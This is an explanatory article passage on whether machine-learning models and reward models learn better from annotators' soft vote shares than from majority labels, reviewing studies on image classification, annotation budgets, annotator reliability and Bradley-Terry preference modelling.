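Votes may do more than uniform softening because they lower a model's confidence most on the kind of image that good models still get wrong, while label smoothing lowers it equally on all images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared networks of different accuracy and found that more accurate networks make a larger share of their errors on images with high label uncertainty, a score based on the CIFAR-10H votes. This result comes from CIFAR-10 and may not carry over to unfamiliar images.

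### Eight methods on four tasks

*Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift* (Wright and Augenstein, 2025) reports the broadest test under shift. It compares majority voting with eight ways of making soft labels, using pretrained RoBERTa for text and a pretrained vision transformer for images. Seven are existing methods, including plain vote shares, softmax and the Dawid and Skene model of annotators' error rates. The eighth averages the labels from the other seven. For the two-class blurry photograph, plain vote shares give cat 0.6 and softmax gives it 0.73, so averaging just those two would give 0.67.

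Each of the four tasks had a different shift between training and test data. In textual entailment, where the model judges whether one sentence supports another, the models trained on 800 pairs from an older dataset and were tested on pairs written by crowd workers. In part-of-speech tagging, they trained on Twitter posts and were tested on Wall Street Journal articles. For toxic comments, different groups of annotators labelled the training and test data. In the image task, the models trained on CIFAR-10H and were tested on the shrunken ImageNet photographs that Peterson and colleagues had used.

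Wright and Augenstein scored uncertainty in a way that helps address the smoothing objection. They divided each model's logits by a single number, chosen to give the best fit on half of the test set, then measured the loss on the other half. This removes most of the advantage a model gains just by being more cautious overall. The table gives F1 (higher is better), then this adjusted loss (lower is better).

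| Training labels | Textual entailment | Part of speech | Toxicity | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60.7 / 0.596 | 69.8 / 0.712 | 68.3 / 0.459 | 84.4 / 0.527 |
| Plain vote shares | 68.3 / 0.637 | 68.5 / 0.708 | 68.9 / 0.613 | 84.5 / 0.488 |
| Average of seven methods | 63.3 / 0.595 | 70.1 / 0.687 | 68.1 / 0.440 | 84.7 / 0.500 |

Only the averaged labels had a lower loss than majority votes on all four tasks. The difference was negligible on textual entailment and between 3% and 5% on the other three. F1 stayed about level except on textual entailment, where results varied so much between runs that none of the differences was statistically significant. The advantage over majority votes in part-of-speech tagging was not significant either under a stricter correction for multiple comparisons.

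Plain vote shares, the soft labels that most of the other experiments used, did worse. They had the lowest loss on images but a higher loss than majority votes on textual entailment and toxicity. Two methods that discount unreliable annotators, GLAD and MACE, also hurt performance on toxicity. They reduced F1 to 60.6 and 64.0, respectively, perhaps because they mistook sincere disagreement about what is toxic for unreliability.

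These gains are much smaller than the 29% and 38% that Peterson and colleagues measured without adjusting for overall confidence. The figures are not directly comparable because the networks and most of the tasks were different, but the contrast fits the view that much of the original gain came from lower confidence overall. Lower confidence is still useful in practice, because Wright and Augenstein needed correct labels for the shifted data to adjust each model, and developers usually have no such labels for unexpected inputs.

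The study also does not fully rule out smoothing, because Wright and Augenstein compare their averaging to label smoothing but did not include ordinary label smoothing among the methods. Their image test may also involve less shift than it seems, because the vision transformer had already trained on ImageNet, the source of the test photographs.

The evidence that soft labels improve uncertainty estimates under shift is stronger than the evidence that they improve accuracy. Peterson and colleagues found accuracy gains of one or two points with networks trained from scratch, but Wright and Augenstein found no significant difference on the same kind of images with a pretrained network. The evidence on uncertainty is still indirect, because neither study measured how many errors a person would catch by checking the model's least confident answers.

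Wright and Augenstein's experiment comes closest to a recent replication with pretrained models, but it covers only shifted inputs. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the adversarial attacks on large pretrained models trained with human votes, so the evidence on attacks still comes mainly from small image networks from 2019 and 2022.

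## How many annotations each item needs, and what annotator error does

Comparisons of soft labels with majority votes have mostly used existing datasets, but a developer building a new one must decide how many votes to buy for each item. Cheng and colleagues offer a theory relevant to this decision, based on a simplified model that treats all disagreement among annotators as random noise. In this model, training on all the votes works better than training on the majority vote when the learner's assumptions about the annotators are right, even though the purpose of majority voting is to remove noise.

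### One boundary, many noisy votes

The model has n items and m annotators, and every annotator answers a yes-or-no question about every item, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. A list of numbers x describes each item. All the annotators combine those numbers using the same list of weights θ, which gives the item a score s, and each answers "cat" with a probability that depends on the score:

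s = θ · x

P(cat) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

An annotator answers "cat" 50% of the time when the score is 0 and 90% of the time when it is 2.2. The annotators have the same standards and answer independently, so when two of them disagree about a photograph, they differ only by chance.

The direction of θ sets the boundary between the photographs that most people would call cats and the rest, so a learner that finds the direction makes the right decisions. Its length sets how quickly agreement rises with distance from the boundary. Doubling every weight doesn't change any decisions, but it turns a probability of 0.6 into 0.69.

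Cheng and colleagues estimate θ by logistic regression, which fits this kind of curve by minimising cross-entropy. They run it once on all n × m votes and once on the n majority-vote labels. Fitting to all the votes is equivalent to fitting to soft labels here, because every item has the same number of votes.

With many items (n), m annotators per item, and features that follow a bell curve, the variance of the learned direction is proportional to 1/(n × m) when training on every vote and to roughly 1/(n × √m) when training on the majority vote. Ignoring constants, going from one annotator per item to nine cuts the variance about ninefold with every vote and about threefold with the majority vote. By the same rough estimate, majority voting needs 81 annotators per item to match training on every vote from nine.

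Regression on majority votes also converges to a θ that is too long, by a factor that grows like √m, because it learns to predict the majority vote of a panel. Regression on all the votes recovers the true length. If 60% of people would answer "cat", a panel of nine returns "cat" 73% of the time. If 80% would, the panel returns "cat" 98% of the time. A model that predicts these majority votes perfectly is overconfident about what any one person would say, and its overconfidence grows with the size of the panel. Cheng and colleagues prove that no method can correct this from the majority labels alone, unless the developer knows how many annotators voted and how their agreement depends on the score.

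### What the majority vote leaves out

Most of the information loss comes from items far from the boundary. Fisher information measures how precisely data can estimate an unknown quantity, here an item's score s. Doubling the information halves the variance of the best possible estimate. If a share p of people would answer "cat", m separate votes provide m × p(1 − p) units of information. For the majority label, Cheng and colleagues' formula is (dρ/ds)² / [ρ(1 − ρ)], where ρ is the probability that the majority label is "cat". The table applies both formulas to a panel of nine.

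| People who would answer "cat" | Information in nine separate votes | Information in their majority vote | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.25 | 1.51 | 67% |
| 60% | 2.16 | 1.29 | 60% |
| 80% | 1.44 | 0.23 | 16% |
| 95% | 0.43 | 0.0007 | 0.2% |

When 95% of people would answer "cat", the majority vote of a panel of nine is almost always "cat". That vote places the photograph on the cat side of the boundary but doesn't show how far from it. The individual votes sometimes include a dissent, and the frequency of dissent across many such photographs indicates the distance. Majority votes vary only for items close to the boundary, and majority voting loses its factor of √m because that zone narrows in proportion to 1/√m as the panel size m grows.

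Contested items provide the most information about the boundary under both kinds of label, which counts against the view that such items are weak supervision. However, the result assumes that all annotators share one boundary.

How much majority voting loses also depends on how many items lie near the boundary. Cheng and colleagues describe this with an exponent β, where the share of items whose probability of "cat" is within ε of one half shrinks like ε^β. A low β means that many items are close to a coin toss. With majority votes, the variance of the direction is proportional to m^(−(2 − β)/2). For features that follow a bell curve, β is 1, which gives the threefold reduction for nine annotators. If β is 0.5, nine annotators give about a fivefold reduction, because majority voting loses less information when most items are hard. If β is above 2, adding annotators makes the majority-vote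 estimate worse, because the labels become so clean that a boundary can separate them almost perfectly, and the logistic loss then keeps pushing the weights to grow.

### When extra votes stop helping

All of this assumes that the logistic curve is correct. If annotators click the wrong button 10% of the time, however clear the photograph is, agreement never exceeds 90%, but the logistic curve approaches 100%. This mismatch between the model and the process that produced the labels is called misspecification.

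In Cheng and colleagues' model, both regressions still find the right direction if there are enough items. With n items and m annotators per item, the regression on all the votes estimates the direction with a variance of the form (A + B/m)/n, where A comes from the mismatch and B from the randomness of the votes. More annotators shrink only the B term, so the variance levels off. With majority votes, the variance keeps falling like 1/√m, because majority votes vary only near the boundary, where almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line.

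Majority voting therefore has lower variance once each item has enough votes, but that may take a lot of votes. Suppose the variance with one vote per item is 1 (leaving out n), and the mismatch accounts for 0.1 of it. With nine votes, the variance is 0.1 + 0.9/9 = 0.2 using all the votes and about 0.33 using the majority. The majority vote has lower variance only above 81 votes per item. If the mismatch accounts for 0.4, three votes are enough. These numbers are made up and ignore constants, but few datasets have 81 votes per item, so the mismatch would have to be fairly serious before a developer had reason to discard votes.

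A developer can also reduce the mismatch. Cheng and colleagues analyse a procedure that roughly estimates the direction, uses it to estimate the true curve from the votes, and then refits the weights with that curve. If the estimated curve converges to the true one, the variance again falls like 1/m. The same holds when annotators differ in skill and the developer can estimate each one's reliability. This mismatch may matter less for neural networks, because they can learn much more flexible relationships than a weighted sum, but the theorems do not cover them.

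Mistakes that the whole panel shares are a more serious problem, because neither method can average them out. The theory also leaves out annotators who disagree because they have different standards, the case perspectivists care about most.

### Tests on birds, small photographs and simulated annotators

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on BlueBirds, which has 108 photographs of two similar species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak. Each photograph has 39 labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. A pretrained network turned each photograph into 25 numbers, and they fitted the two regressions with between 1 and 35 annotators, repeating the experiment 100 times. They counted a prediction as wrong in proportion to the share of annotators who disagreed with it, so even an ideal model would have some error. Both methods improved with more annotators, but using all the votes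 gave significantly lower classification error and better calibration than using majority labels. With so few photographs, majority labels may be easy to separate perfectly, which makes logistic regression unstable, so the gap could be smaller in a larger dataset.

Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern on the 441 contested images from CIFAR-10H, using up to 45 annotators. Adding annotators improved majority voting, but less than it improved training on all the votes. On the full dataset, the two methods performed similarly. This fits the theory imperfectly, because they expected separate votes to have a larger advantage on easier problems. They attribute the similar results to annotators being unanimous on most of the yes-or-no items, where both methods receive the same label. The theoretical advantage on clear items depends on rare dissenting votes, and a dataset of 10,000 images may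 have too few.

No large dataset had enough votes for a further test, so the researchers simulated annotators for the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10. They drew labels from a trained network's probabilities, sharpening them to imitate experts or flattening them to imitate careless workers. Training on all the votes gave the lowest error against the simulated truth. Dawid and Skene's method and GLAD, which both estimate annotators' reliability, did better with soft labels than with hard ones, but even their hard labels gave a lower error than majority voting. The experiment's design favours using all the votes, however, because the learner had the same form as the process that generated the labels.

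### Spending a fixed budget

The theory also lets us compare repeated votes with new items. If the logistic curve is right and training uses all the votes, the variance depends only on the total number of votes, n × m, however the developer divides them among items. The next table applies the formulas to 12,000 votes, the budget in *Clean or Annotate*, and gives the variance relative to one vote on each of 12,000 items. Lower is better, and the figures again ignore constants.

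| Items × votes per item | All votes, right curve | Majority vote | All votes, mismatch dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,000 × 3 | 1 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 1,333 × 9 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Repeating votes never beats labelling new items in this table, so the cost argument against repeated annotation is sound within the model. When the curve is right, that argument is stronger against majority voting than against soft labels. A developer who buys three votes per item and keeps only the majority label gets about as much from 12,000 votes as from 6,900 votes spread one per item.

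Single votes can teach a model about disagreement if the model pools similar items. For example, if it sees a thousand blurry photographs with one vote each, and 600 of the votes are for cat, the best prediction for a photograph of that kind is a 0.6 probability of cat. But a large network may memorise each vote instead. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment, a network trained for 50 epochs on the same sampled vote for each item matched the annotators almost as badly as one trained on majority votes.

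The table also leaves out the cost of the items. If finding and preparing a photograph costs as much as four votes, a budget worth 12,000 votes pays for 2,400 photographs with one vote each or 1,333 photographs with five. The second plan yields 6,667 votes, so the variance with all the votes is 2.8 times lower. With majority votes, the second plan is better by a factor of only about 1.2. Repeated votes make most sense for items that are expensive to obtain, such as patient scans and rare events.

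The idea that both items and labels cost money goes back at least to *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008), which *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) cites for it. Sheng and colleagues also proposed a training method, which *Learning with Confidence* (De Vries and Thierens, 2024) describes as making one copy of an item for each class and weighting the copies by the votes. With cross-entropy, this is the same as training on a soft label. A 2011 follow-up by Sheng found that methods of this type did better than methods based on majority voting.

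Experiments with a fixed labeling budget give less clear results than the theory. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) reports an experiment on search systems in which a language model had marked the passages that answer each query. The researchers used one passage for every query, two for half of the queries, three for a third, or four for a quarter. The quality of the top results fell as they concentrated the labels on fewer queries. This supports spreading labels across many items, but only by analogy, because the extra labels were for additional passages, not repeat labels of the same passage.

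*Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) compares ways to spend an annotation budget in object detection, where annotators draw boxes around the objects in an image. It tests single labels, mixtures of single and repeated labels, and as much repetition as the budget allows. Repeated labels did not always bring a significant advantage, although they could help when the budget was tight. The paper does not settle how a developer could tell in advance which division of the budget will work best.

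*Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* proposes dividing the annotation budget unevenly, so that some items get several votes, others get one and the rest get none. The test set is an obvious place for the extra votes, since soft evaluation needs several votes per item even if each training item has only one.

None of these experiments settles Plank's hypothesis that richer labels reduce the number of items a model needs. A direct test would compare soft labels on 4,000 items with single labels on 12,000, using the same annotators. The repeated-label condition in *Clean or Annotate* matches these sizes, but it reduces the three votes on each item to a majority label. When the set of items is fixed, a few votes per item may be enough. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's soft-label models matched the annotators only slightly better with 50 votes per image than with 5.

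### Asking six people for probabilities

A developer can also try to get more information from each annotator. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller asked 248 people about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, mostly ones on which the CIFAR-10H annotators had disagreed most. Each participant named the most likely class and gave it a probability, could do the same for a second class, and ticked any classes that were definitely wrong. The researchers spread the remaining probability over the classes the person had neither named nor ruled out. If someone gave truck 70% and automobile 20% and ruled out six other classes, the last two received 5% each. The researchers then averaged about six such answers per image to produce its soft label.

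Votes can miss uncertainty that these answers capture. If every annotator is 51% sure that a photograph shows a cat and 49% sure that it shows a dog, they all vote for cat, and the annotator distribution is (1, 0). Annotators can also each be certain and still disagree. To bring individual uncertainty closer to disagreement among annotators, Collins and colleagues asked participants to consider how 100 other crowd workers would respond.

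The researchers then trained three kinds of network on these labels or on the CIFAR-10H votes for 900 of the images. The table shows results when training sampled one person's answer at each step. This worked better than averaging the answers for both datasets. Lower is better in the last three columns. FGSM is the one-step adversarial attack that Peterson and colleagues used.

| Information from each person | People per image | Estimated time per image | Cross-entropy against CIFAR-10H | Calibration error | Loss under FGSM |
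|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote (CIFAR-10H) | 51 | 92 s | 1.293 | 0.194 | 8.58 |
| Everything described above | 6 | 192 s | 1.281 | 0.184 | 8.41 |
| Two likeliest classes, no probabilities | 6 | 77 s | 1.300 | 0.180 | 8.64 |
| Likeliest class and its probability | 6 | 77 s | 1.320 | 0.187 | 8.65 |

In a study by Collins and colleagues, six people's answers were about as useful as 51 people's votes. The researchers call the gains over votes substantial, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap on all three measures, so it is safer to treat the two as about equally useful.

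Collecting full answers from fewer people can take more total time than collecting votes from many. A full answer took a median of 32 seconds and a vote about 1.8 seconds, so six full answers took about twice as long as the 51 votes. At the base rate of $8 an hour that Collins and colleagues paid, six answers cost about 43 cents, compared with about 38 cents for an image's votes in CIFAR-10H. In their comparison with one person per image, the loss under FGSM was 12.6 for full answers and 19.2 for votes, but a fair comparison would use 18 votes per image, which take as long as one full answer. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage is unclear once they account for time. Their method makes more sense when annotators are scarce, as medical specialists are, than when the main cost is paying for their time.

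The shorter questionnaires may be the better choice, because they gave similar results to 51 votes in less estimated time. The estimates assume that each part of the full answer took equally long. Collins and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities help, since leaving them out raised cross-entropy from 1.281 to 1.300, but that difference is also well within the confidence intervals.

Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, reach a compatible result in a simulation. They treated a trained network's probabilities as the truth for each of eight datasets and drew one hard label per item from them. They then gave 90% of the target to that label and 10% to the likeliest other class, so "cat" became (0.9, 0.1) if dog was the runner-up. These targets gave higher accuracy than hard labels, label smoothing and self-distillation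 (training a second network on the first one's predictions) on every dataset and at every training size. Splitting the 10% equally between the two likeliest other classes generally did better still on the four image datasets, while a single runner-up was usually as good or better on the other four. Neither version consistently beat training on the true probabilities. The runner-up also came from the true probabilities, so a human annotator would sometimes name the wrong one. Still, asking annotators for a second choice takes little effort and may provide most of the benefit of soft labels.

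### Noisy and miscalibrated soft labels

Critics worry that a model trained on soft labels will learn the annotators' mistakes. Sugiyama and Uchida prove an upper limit on a model's error that grows with the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the soft labels. Part of that limit remains no matter how many items there are, so more data may not make up for bad labels. The theorem is less useful in practice because KL divergence is infinite when a label gives zero probability to a class that is actually possible. Their own runner-up labels do this, so the theorem gives no finite limit for the method that worked in their experiments.

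De Vries and Thierens test the effect of errors more directly. In one simulation, they drew points from two overlapping bell curves and estimated the centre of each. With hard labels, they averaged the points in each class, and with soft labels, they averaged all the points, weighting each by its probability of belonging to the class. Exact soft labels gave better estimates at every sample size from 4 to 10,000, especially when data were scarce or one class was rare. They then added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the soft labels and left the hard labels clean. Soft labels still gave better estimates with fewer than about 50 points, but hard labels did better with more.

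This result probably arose because the researchers cut off the noisy probabilities at 0 and 1, which kept the random errors from averaging out even in a large sample. An error can lower a probability of 0.98 by 0.1 but can raise it by only 0.02, so errors on clear items pull the probabilities towards the middle on average. The comparison also disadvantages soft labels, because annotators who give noisy probabilities seldom give perfect hard labels.

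A larger experiment used 17 real datasets with artificial labels. De Vries and Thierens trained a model on each dataset and treated its predictions as the true labels. They then hid some of the features and calculated the probability of each class given the remaining features. These probabilities were the soft labels, and the most likely class was the hard label. They compared several ways of training on each kind of label, using four standard classifiers, some alone and some in ensembles that average many models' predictions.

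Without noise, the best soft-label ensemble significantly outperformed the best hard-label ensemble with three of the four classifiers and performed about as well with the fourth. For single models, the results depended on the classifier. With a support vector machine, the weighted-copies method did worse than training on the most likely class.

The researchers then distorted the soft labels in ways that psychologists have observed when people estimate probabilities. Their formula is

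p′ = p ± (β/k) sin(kπp)

where p is the true probability of the most likely class, p′ is the stated one, and β is the strength of the distortion. With k = 1, annotators state probabilities that are generally too high or too low. With k = 2, they state probabilities that are too extreme or too close to one half. The table shows the average effect at the strongest setting, β = 0.3.

| Distortion | Stated when the true probability is 0.6 | Stated when it is 0.8 |
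|---|---|---|
| Too high | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Too low | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Too extreme | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Too close to one half | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Soft-label ensembles had the highest AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one) under all four distortions, even though three of them should have given hard labels an advantage. With two classes, only the "too low" distortion changes which class is more likely, so the other three leave hard labels almost unchanged. The soft-label ensembles' predictions were also closer to the true probabilities on datasets with high uncertainty, but the two kinds of label performed more similarly on datasets with low uncertainty.

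Random noise was more damaging. Like careless clicking, it moved part of the probability from each class to the others, so 30% noise turned a label of 0.9 into 0.66 on average. When the true labels were fairly certain, hard-label ensembles matched or slightly exceeded soft-label ones in AUC at high noise levels, and they came closer to the true probabilities. When the true labels were uncertain, soft-label ensembles kept the higher AUC, though hard-label ensembles were still generally closer to the true probabilities. The AUC results fit the conditional view that careless mistakes harm soft labels most on clear items, but they do not support a general claim that noisy soft labels are worse than hard ones.

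De Vries and Thierens also used a hospital dataset in which medical experts had judged whether patients had a urinary tract infection and rated their confidence from 5 to 10. For the 717 cases with complete urine tests, they converted the ratings into soft labels, so a confidence of 8 became (0.8, 0.2). Models trained on soft labels predicted the experts' diagnoses about as well as models trained on hard labels, and predicted the experts' confidence more accurately. The dataset has no independent record of who had an infection, so if the experts were overconfident, a model scored better by reproducing their overconfidence.

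De Vries and Thierens tried removing different percentages of the most uncertain items from the 17 datasets, and on average no version beat a hard-label ensemble trained on all the items. Results tended to be better the fewer items they removed. The labels had no added noise, so the test shows that ambiguous items are useful when their labels are right. Uma and colleagues found much the same with real annotators in their survey, where discarding contested items lowered accuracy on five of the six datasets.

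### Weighting votes by reliability

A developer who knows how often annotators make mistakes can correct for them without returning to a hard label. The method goes back to Dawid and Skene, and Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, in *When Annotators Disagree*, give a recent version. It uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that each class is the true one, given the votes:

P(class c | votes) ∝ P(c) × Π P(vote | c)

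The product has one factor for each annotator. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and each annotator is right 80% of the time. If three annotators vote for cat and two for dog, the odds for cat are (0.8³ × 0.2²) to (0.2³ × 0.8²), or 4 to 1. The soft label is therefore (0.8, 0.2) instead of the vote shares (0.6, 0.4). When annotators differ in skill, an expert can outweigh a majority. If two people who are right 60% of the time answer "cat" and one who is right 95% of the time answers "dog", the probability of cat is only about 0.11.

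These soft labels express uncertainty about which answer is true, and that uncertainty disappears as votes accumulate. Bucarelli and colleagues prove that with infinitely many annotators the soft label converges to a hard label on the true class. In the example with 80% accuracy, a vote of 31 to 20 already gives odds of more than four million to one for the majority answer. The annotator distribution would instead settle at the share of people who choose each answer, which might well be 60–40. Reliability weighting is therefore a good way to handle annotator mistakes when items have a right answer, as most medical images do, and Cheng and colleagues' simulation supports it for that case.

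Bucarelli and colleagues estimate the error rate from how often annotators agree. If two annotators are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of two-class items, so an observed agreement of 68% implies an error rate of 20%. For C equally common classes, with errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, the general formula is

error rate = (1 − 1/C) × (1 − √κ)

where κ is Cohen's kappa. Annotators who share a misconception agree more often, so the formula makes them look more reliable than they are.

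The formula also counts every disagreement as an error. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, annotators who said whether they personally found posts hateful had a kappa of 0.20. The formula gives them an error rate of about 28%, although they were reporting their own feelings and may have made few mistakes. Annotators with detailed guidelines had a kappa of 0.78, which gives an error rate of about 6%. Both rates are approximate because the experiment used Fleiss' kappa and the classes may not be equally common. Discounting minority votes makes sense for the group with guidelines, but for the other group it would discard sincere opinions, as it may have done in Wright and Augenstein's toxicity task.

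## Fitting reward models to split preferences

Reward models learn from annotators, who usually compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Careful annotators can disagree without anyone making a mistake, for example when judging two answers about a gift necklace. The reward model has to score each response separately, so developers need an assumption that connects scores to choices.

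### From votes to a reward gap

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the reward gap is Δ = r₁ − r₂, and a person prefers the first response with probability

σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

A gap of 0 between two responses' scores corresponds to a 50% probability that the first is preferred, a gap of 1.10 to 75%, and a gap of 2.20 to 90%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every response's score doesn't change them.

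If p is the soft preference label, the share of annotators who preferred the first response, the loss is the two-class cross-entropy:

L(Δ) = −p ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p) ln σ(−Δ)

Its derivative is again the prediction minus the target, σ(Δ) − p. This is zero when σ(Δ) = p, and solving for the gap gives

Δ = ln [p / (1 − p)]

If three of four annotators prefer the first response, p is 0.75 and the best gap between the two scores is ln 3, or 1.10. If they split 2 to 2, the best gap is 0, so the model should score the responses equally. A majority-vote label turns the 3-to-1 vote into p = 1, and no finite gap is optimal, as with the blurry photograph.

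| Votes | Soft preference label | Best gap, soft label | Best gap, majority-vote label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 1 | No finite optimum | No finite optimum |
| 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 | No finite optimum |
| 2 to 2 | 0.5 | 0 | No majority, so the developer breaks the tie or drops the pair |

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) find it surprising that developers usually reduce annotators' votes to a single label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, minimizing the soft-label loss maximizes the likelihood of the votes, and the vote share shows how close the two responses' reward scores are.

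Four votes give only a rough estimate of that share, though. If people in general are evenly divided over a pair, a panel of four will be unanimous one time in eight. The soft label is then 1 or 0, and training on it pushes the gap between the two rewards to grow without limit, even though the correct gap is 0.

### Logistic regression on differences

Halpern and colleagues describe a common way to build a reward model. The developer removes the final layer of a language model, attaches a new layer that outputs a score, and trains only that layer. The rest of the network turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers φ, and the score is a weighted sum, θ · φ. The gap between two responses is then

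Δ = θ · φ₁ − θ · φ₂ = θ · (φ₁ − φ₂)

This is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Cheng, Asi and Duchi analysed the same model with photographs instead of pairs of responses. Their results, including the advantage of keeping every vote, apply here if all the annotators share the same weights θ and differ only by chance.

Suppose instead that 60% of people like long answers and 40% like short ones, equally strongly. When one response is longer by one unit, the first group prefers it with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12. Overall, 58% of people prefer it, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.31. When the difference in length doubles, the logistic curve predicts a reward gap of 0.61 and a share of 65%. The true share is just under 60% and can never exceed 60%, because 40% of people dislike long answers however long they get.

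This kind of misspecification can make majority voting more robust than soft labels, but only when each item has enough votes, and preference datasets seldom have more than a few per item. Majority voting also wouldn't fix the underlying problem. If the two groups were the same size, soft and majority labels would both teach the model that length doesn't matter, even though everybody cares about it.

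### Few votes and low agreement

Preference data is far from meeting the shared-taste condition. Zhang and colleagues measured annotator agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa and found 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for the version of HelpSteer2 with its discarded annotations restored. They call preferences diverging when annotators disagree about which response is better, excluding pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 had diverging preferences. Most of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H is slight by comparison, so the choice between hard and soft labels matters more for preference data.

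Repeated votes are also rare. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier public preference datasets had either one annotator per pair or several annotations already merged into one label. Halpern and colleagues wanted to use a well-known dataset of Reddit summaries, but most of its comparisons had a single labeller and only 3,217 had more.

Developers commonly collect one vote per pair, which makes the soft label and the majority-vote label the same. Training on these single votes is still closer to training on soft labels than to majority voting. If 75% of people prefer a response, a single vote favours it 75% of the time, while the majority of a panel of four, with ties broken at random, favours it 84% of the time. A reward model that pooled many such pairs would learn the correct reward gap of 1.10 from single votes but a gap of 1.69 from majority votes. A developer who buys extra votes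 but keeps only the majority therefore makes the reward model overconfident.

### Training on every annotation

Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2025) trained reward models from the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3, some on majority-vote labels and others on all annotations. They then recorded the probability each model gave to the response it scored higher. The table shows the averages of these probabilities for Bradley-Terry models on held-out pairs.

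| Annotators' judgments of the pair | MultiPref, majority vote | MultiPref, all annotations | HelpSteer2, majority vote | HelpSteer2, all annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Significant preferences both ways | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

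Training on all annotations lowered confidence, as the algebra predicts, but by about as much on agreed pairs as on contested ones. On MultiPref, the model's confidence was 0.663 on pairs that divided people and 0.669 on pairs on which they agreed. It was even slightly higher when some annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses.

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy as how often a reward model's choice matched an individual annotator's. On MultiPref, accuracy was 66.3% with majority votes and 64.8% with all annotations. On HelpSteer2, it was 68.3% and 67.8%. With about 500 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of up to 2 percentage points, so neither small drop is clear evidence of harm.

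These figures also show that training on all annotations improved calibration on average. The MultiPref model trained on majority votes had an average confidence of 76.2% across all test pairs, about 10 points above its accuracy. The model trained on all annotations had an average confidence of 64.7%, against an accuracy of 64.8%. But a good average can hide errors on individual items, as it did with the sharp and blurry photographs. The reward model had learned how much people disagree in general but not which pairs they disagree about, so label smoothing might have improved average calibration just as much.

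In theory, a Bradley-Terry model can do better, since the reward gap that best fits an evenly split pair is 0. The models may have failed because responses that divide people tend to be very different from each other. In a linear reward model, the gap is a weighted sum of feature differences, so it tends to be large when one response is much longer or more elaborate than the other. Tied responses are probably more alike, which would explain why the models' predictions were less confident on ties.

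### Predicting a mean and a variance

Zhang and colleagues then tried a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response, treating people's opinions of the response as a bell curve. They divided the possible differences between two responses' rewards into ranges. A difference below 0.5 in either direction counted as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. They trained the model to match the share of annotators who gave each answer, with KL divergence as the loss. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a model to predict the distribution of annotators' ratings from 1 to 5.

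The researchers tested whether the models could detect contested pairs by measuring AUROC, here the probability that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. They treated a smaller reward gap as a sign of disagreement for the ordinary models, and a smaller gap between the means relative to the spread of the two curves for the new model.

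| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority vote | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all annotations | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier training method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new training method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
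| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Both Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing at detecting contested pairs. The new mean-and-variance model detected some of them without losing accuracy, although its AUROC of 0.615 is modest.

The comparison does not show that the variance alone made the difference. The new model learned from ties and from the strength of each preference. The earlier method also predicts a variance but ignores ties and strength, and it did much worse, so some of the gain may come from richer labels. The researchers also used 500 further pairs to tune the weight of the spread in the detection score, an adjustment the Bradley-Terry models did not have.

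Language models that act as judges had the same weakness as ordinary reward models. One judge picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73.1% of its agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues used their ratings model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on such a judge. In 21 of them, one chatbot complied and another refused, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could use a similar ratings model to find contested pairs in training data, which would cost less than collecting several annotations for every pair.

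### Soft labels and majority votes on four datasets

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of label more directly, by training Bradley-Terry models of several sizes on soft preference labels and on majority votes from the same pairs. Three of the datasets, MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, have human votes. In the fourth, PersonalLLM, the votes come from ten reward models. The two test benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P, require a reward model to pick the better of two responses. Each cell of the table gives the soft-label result first.

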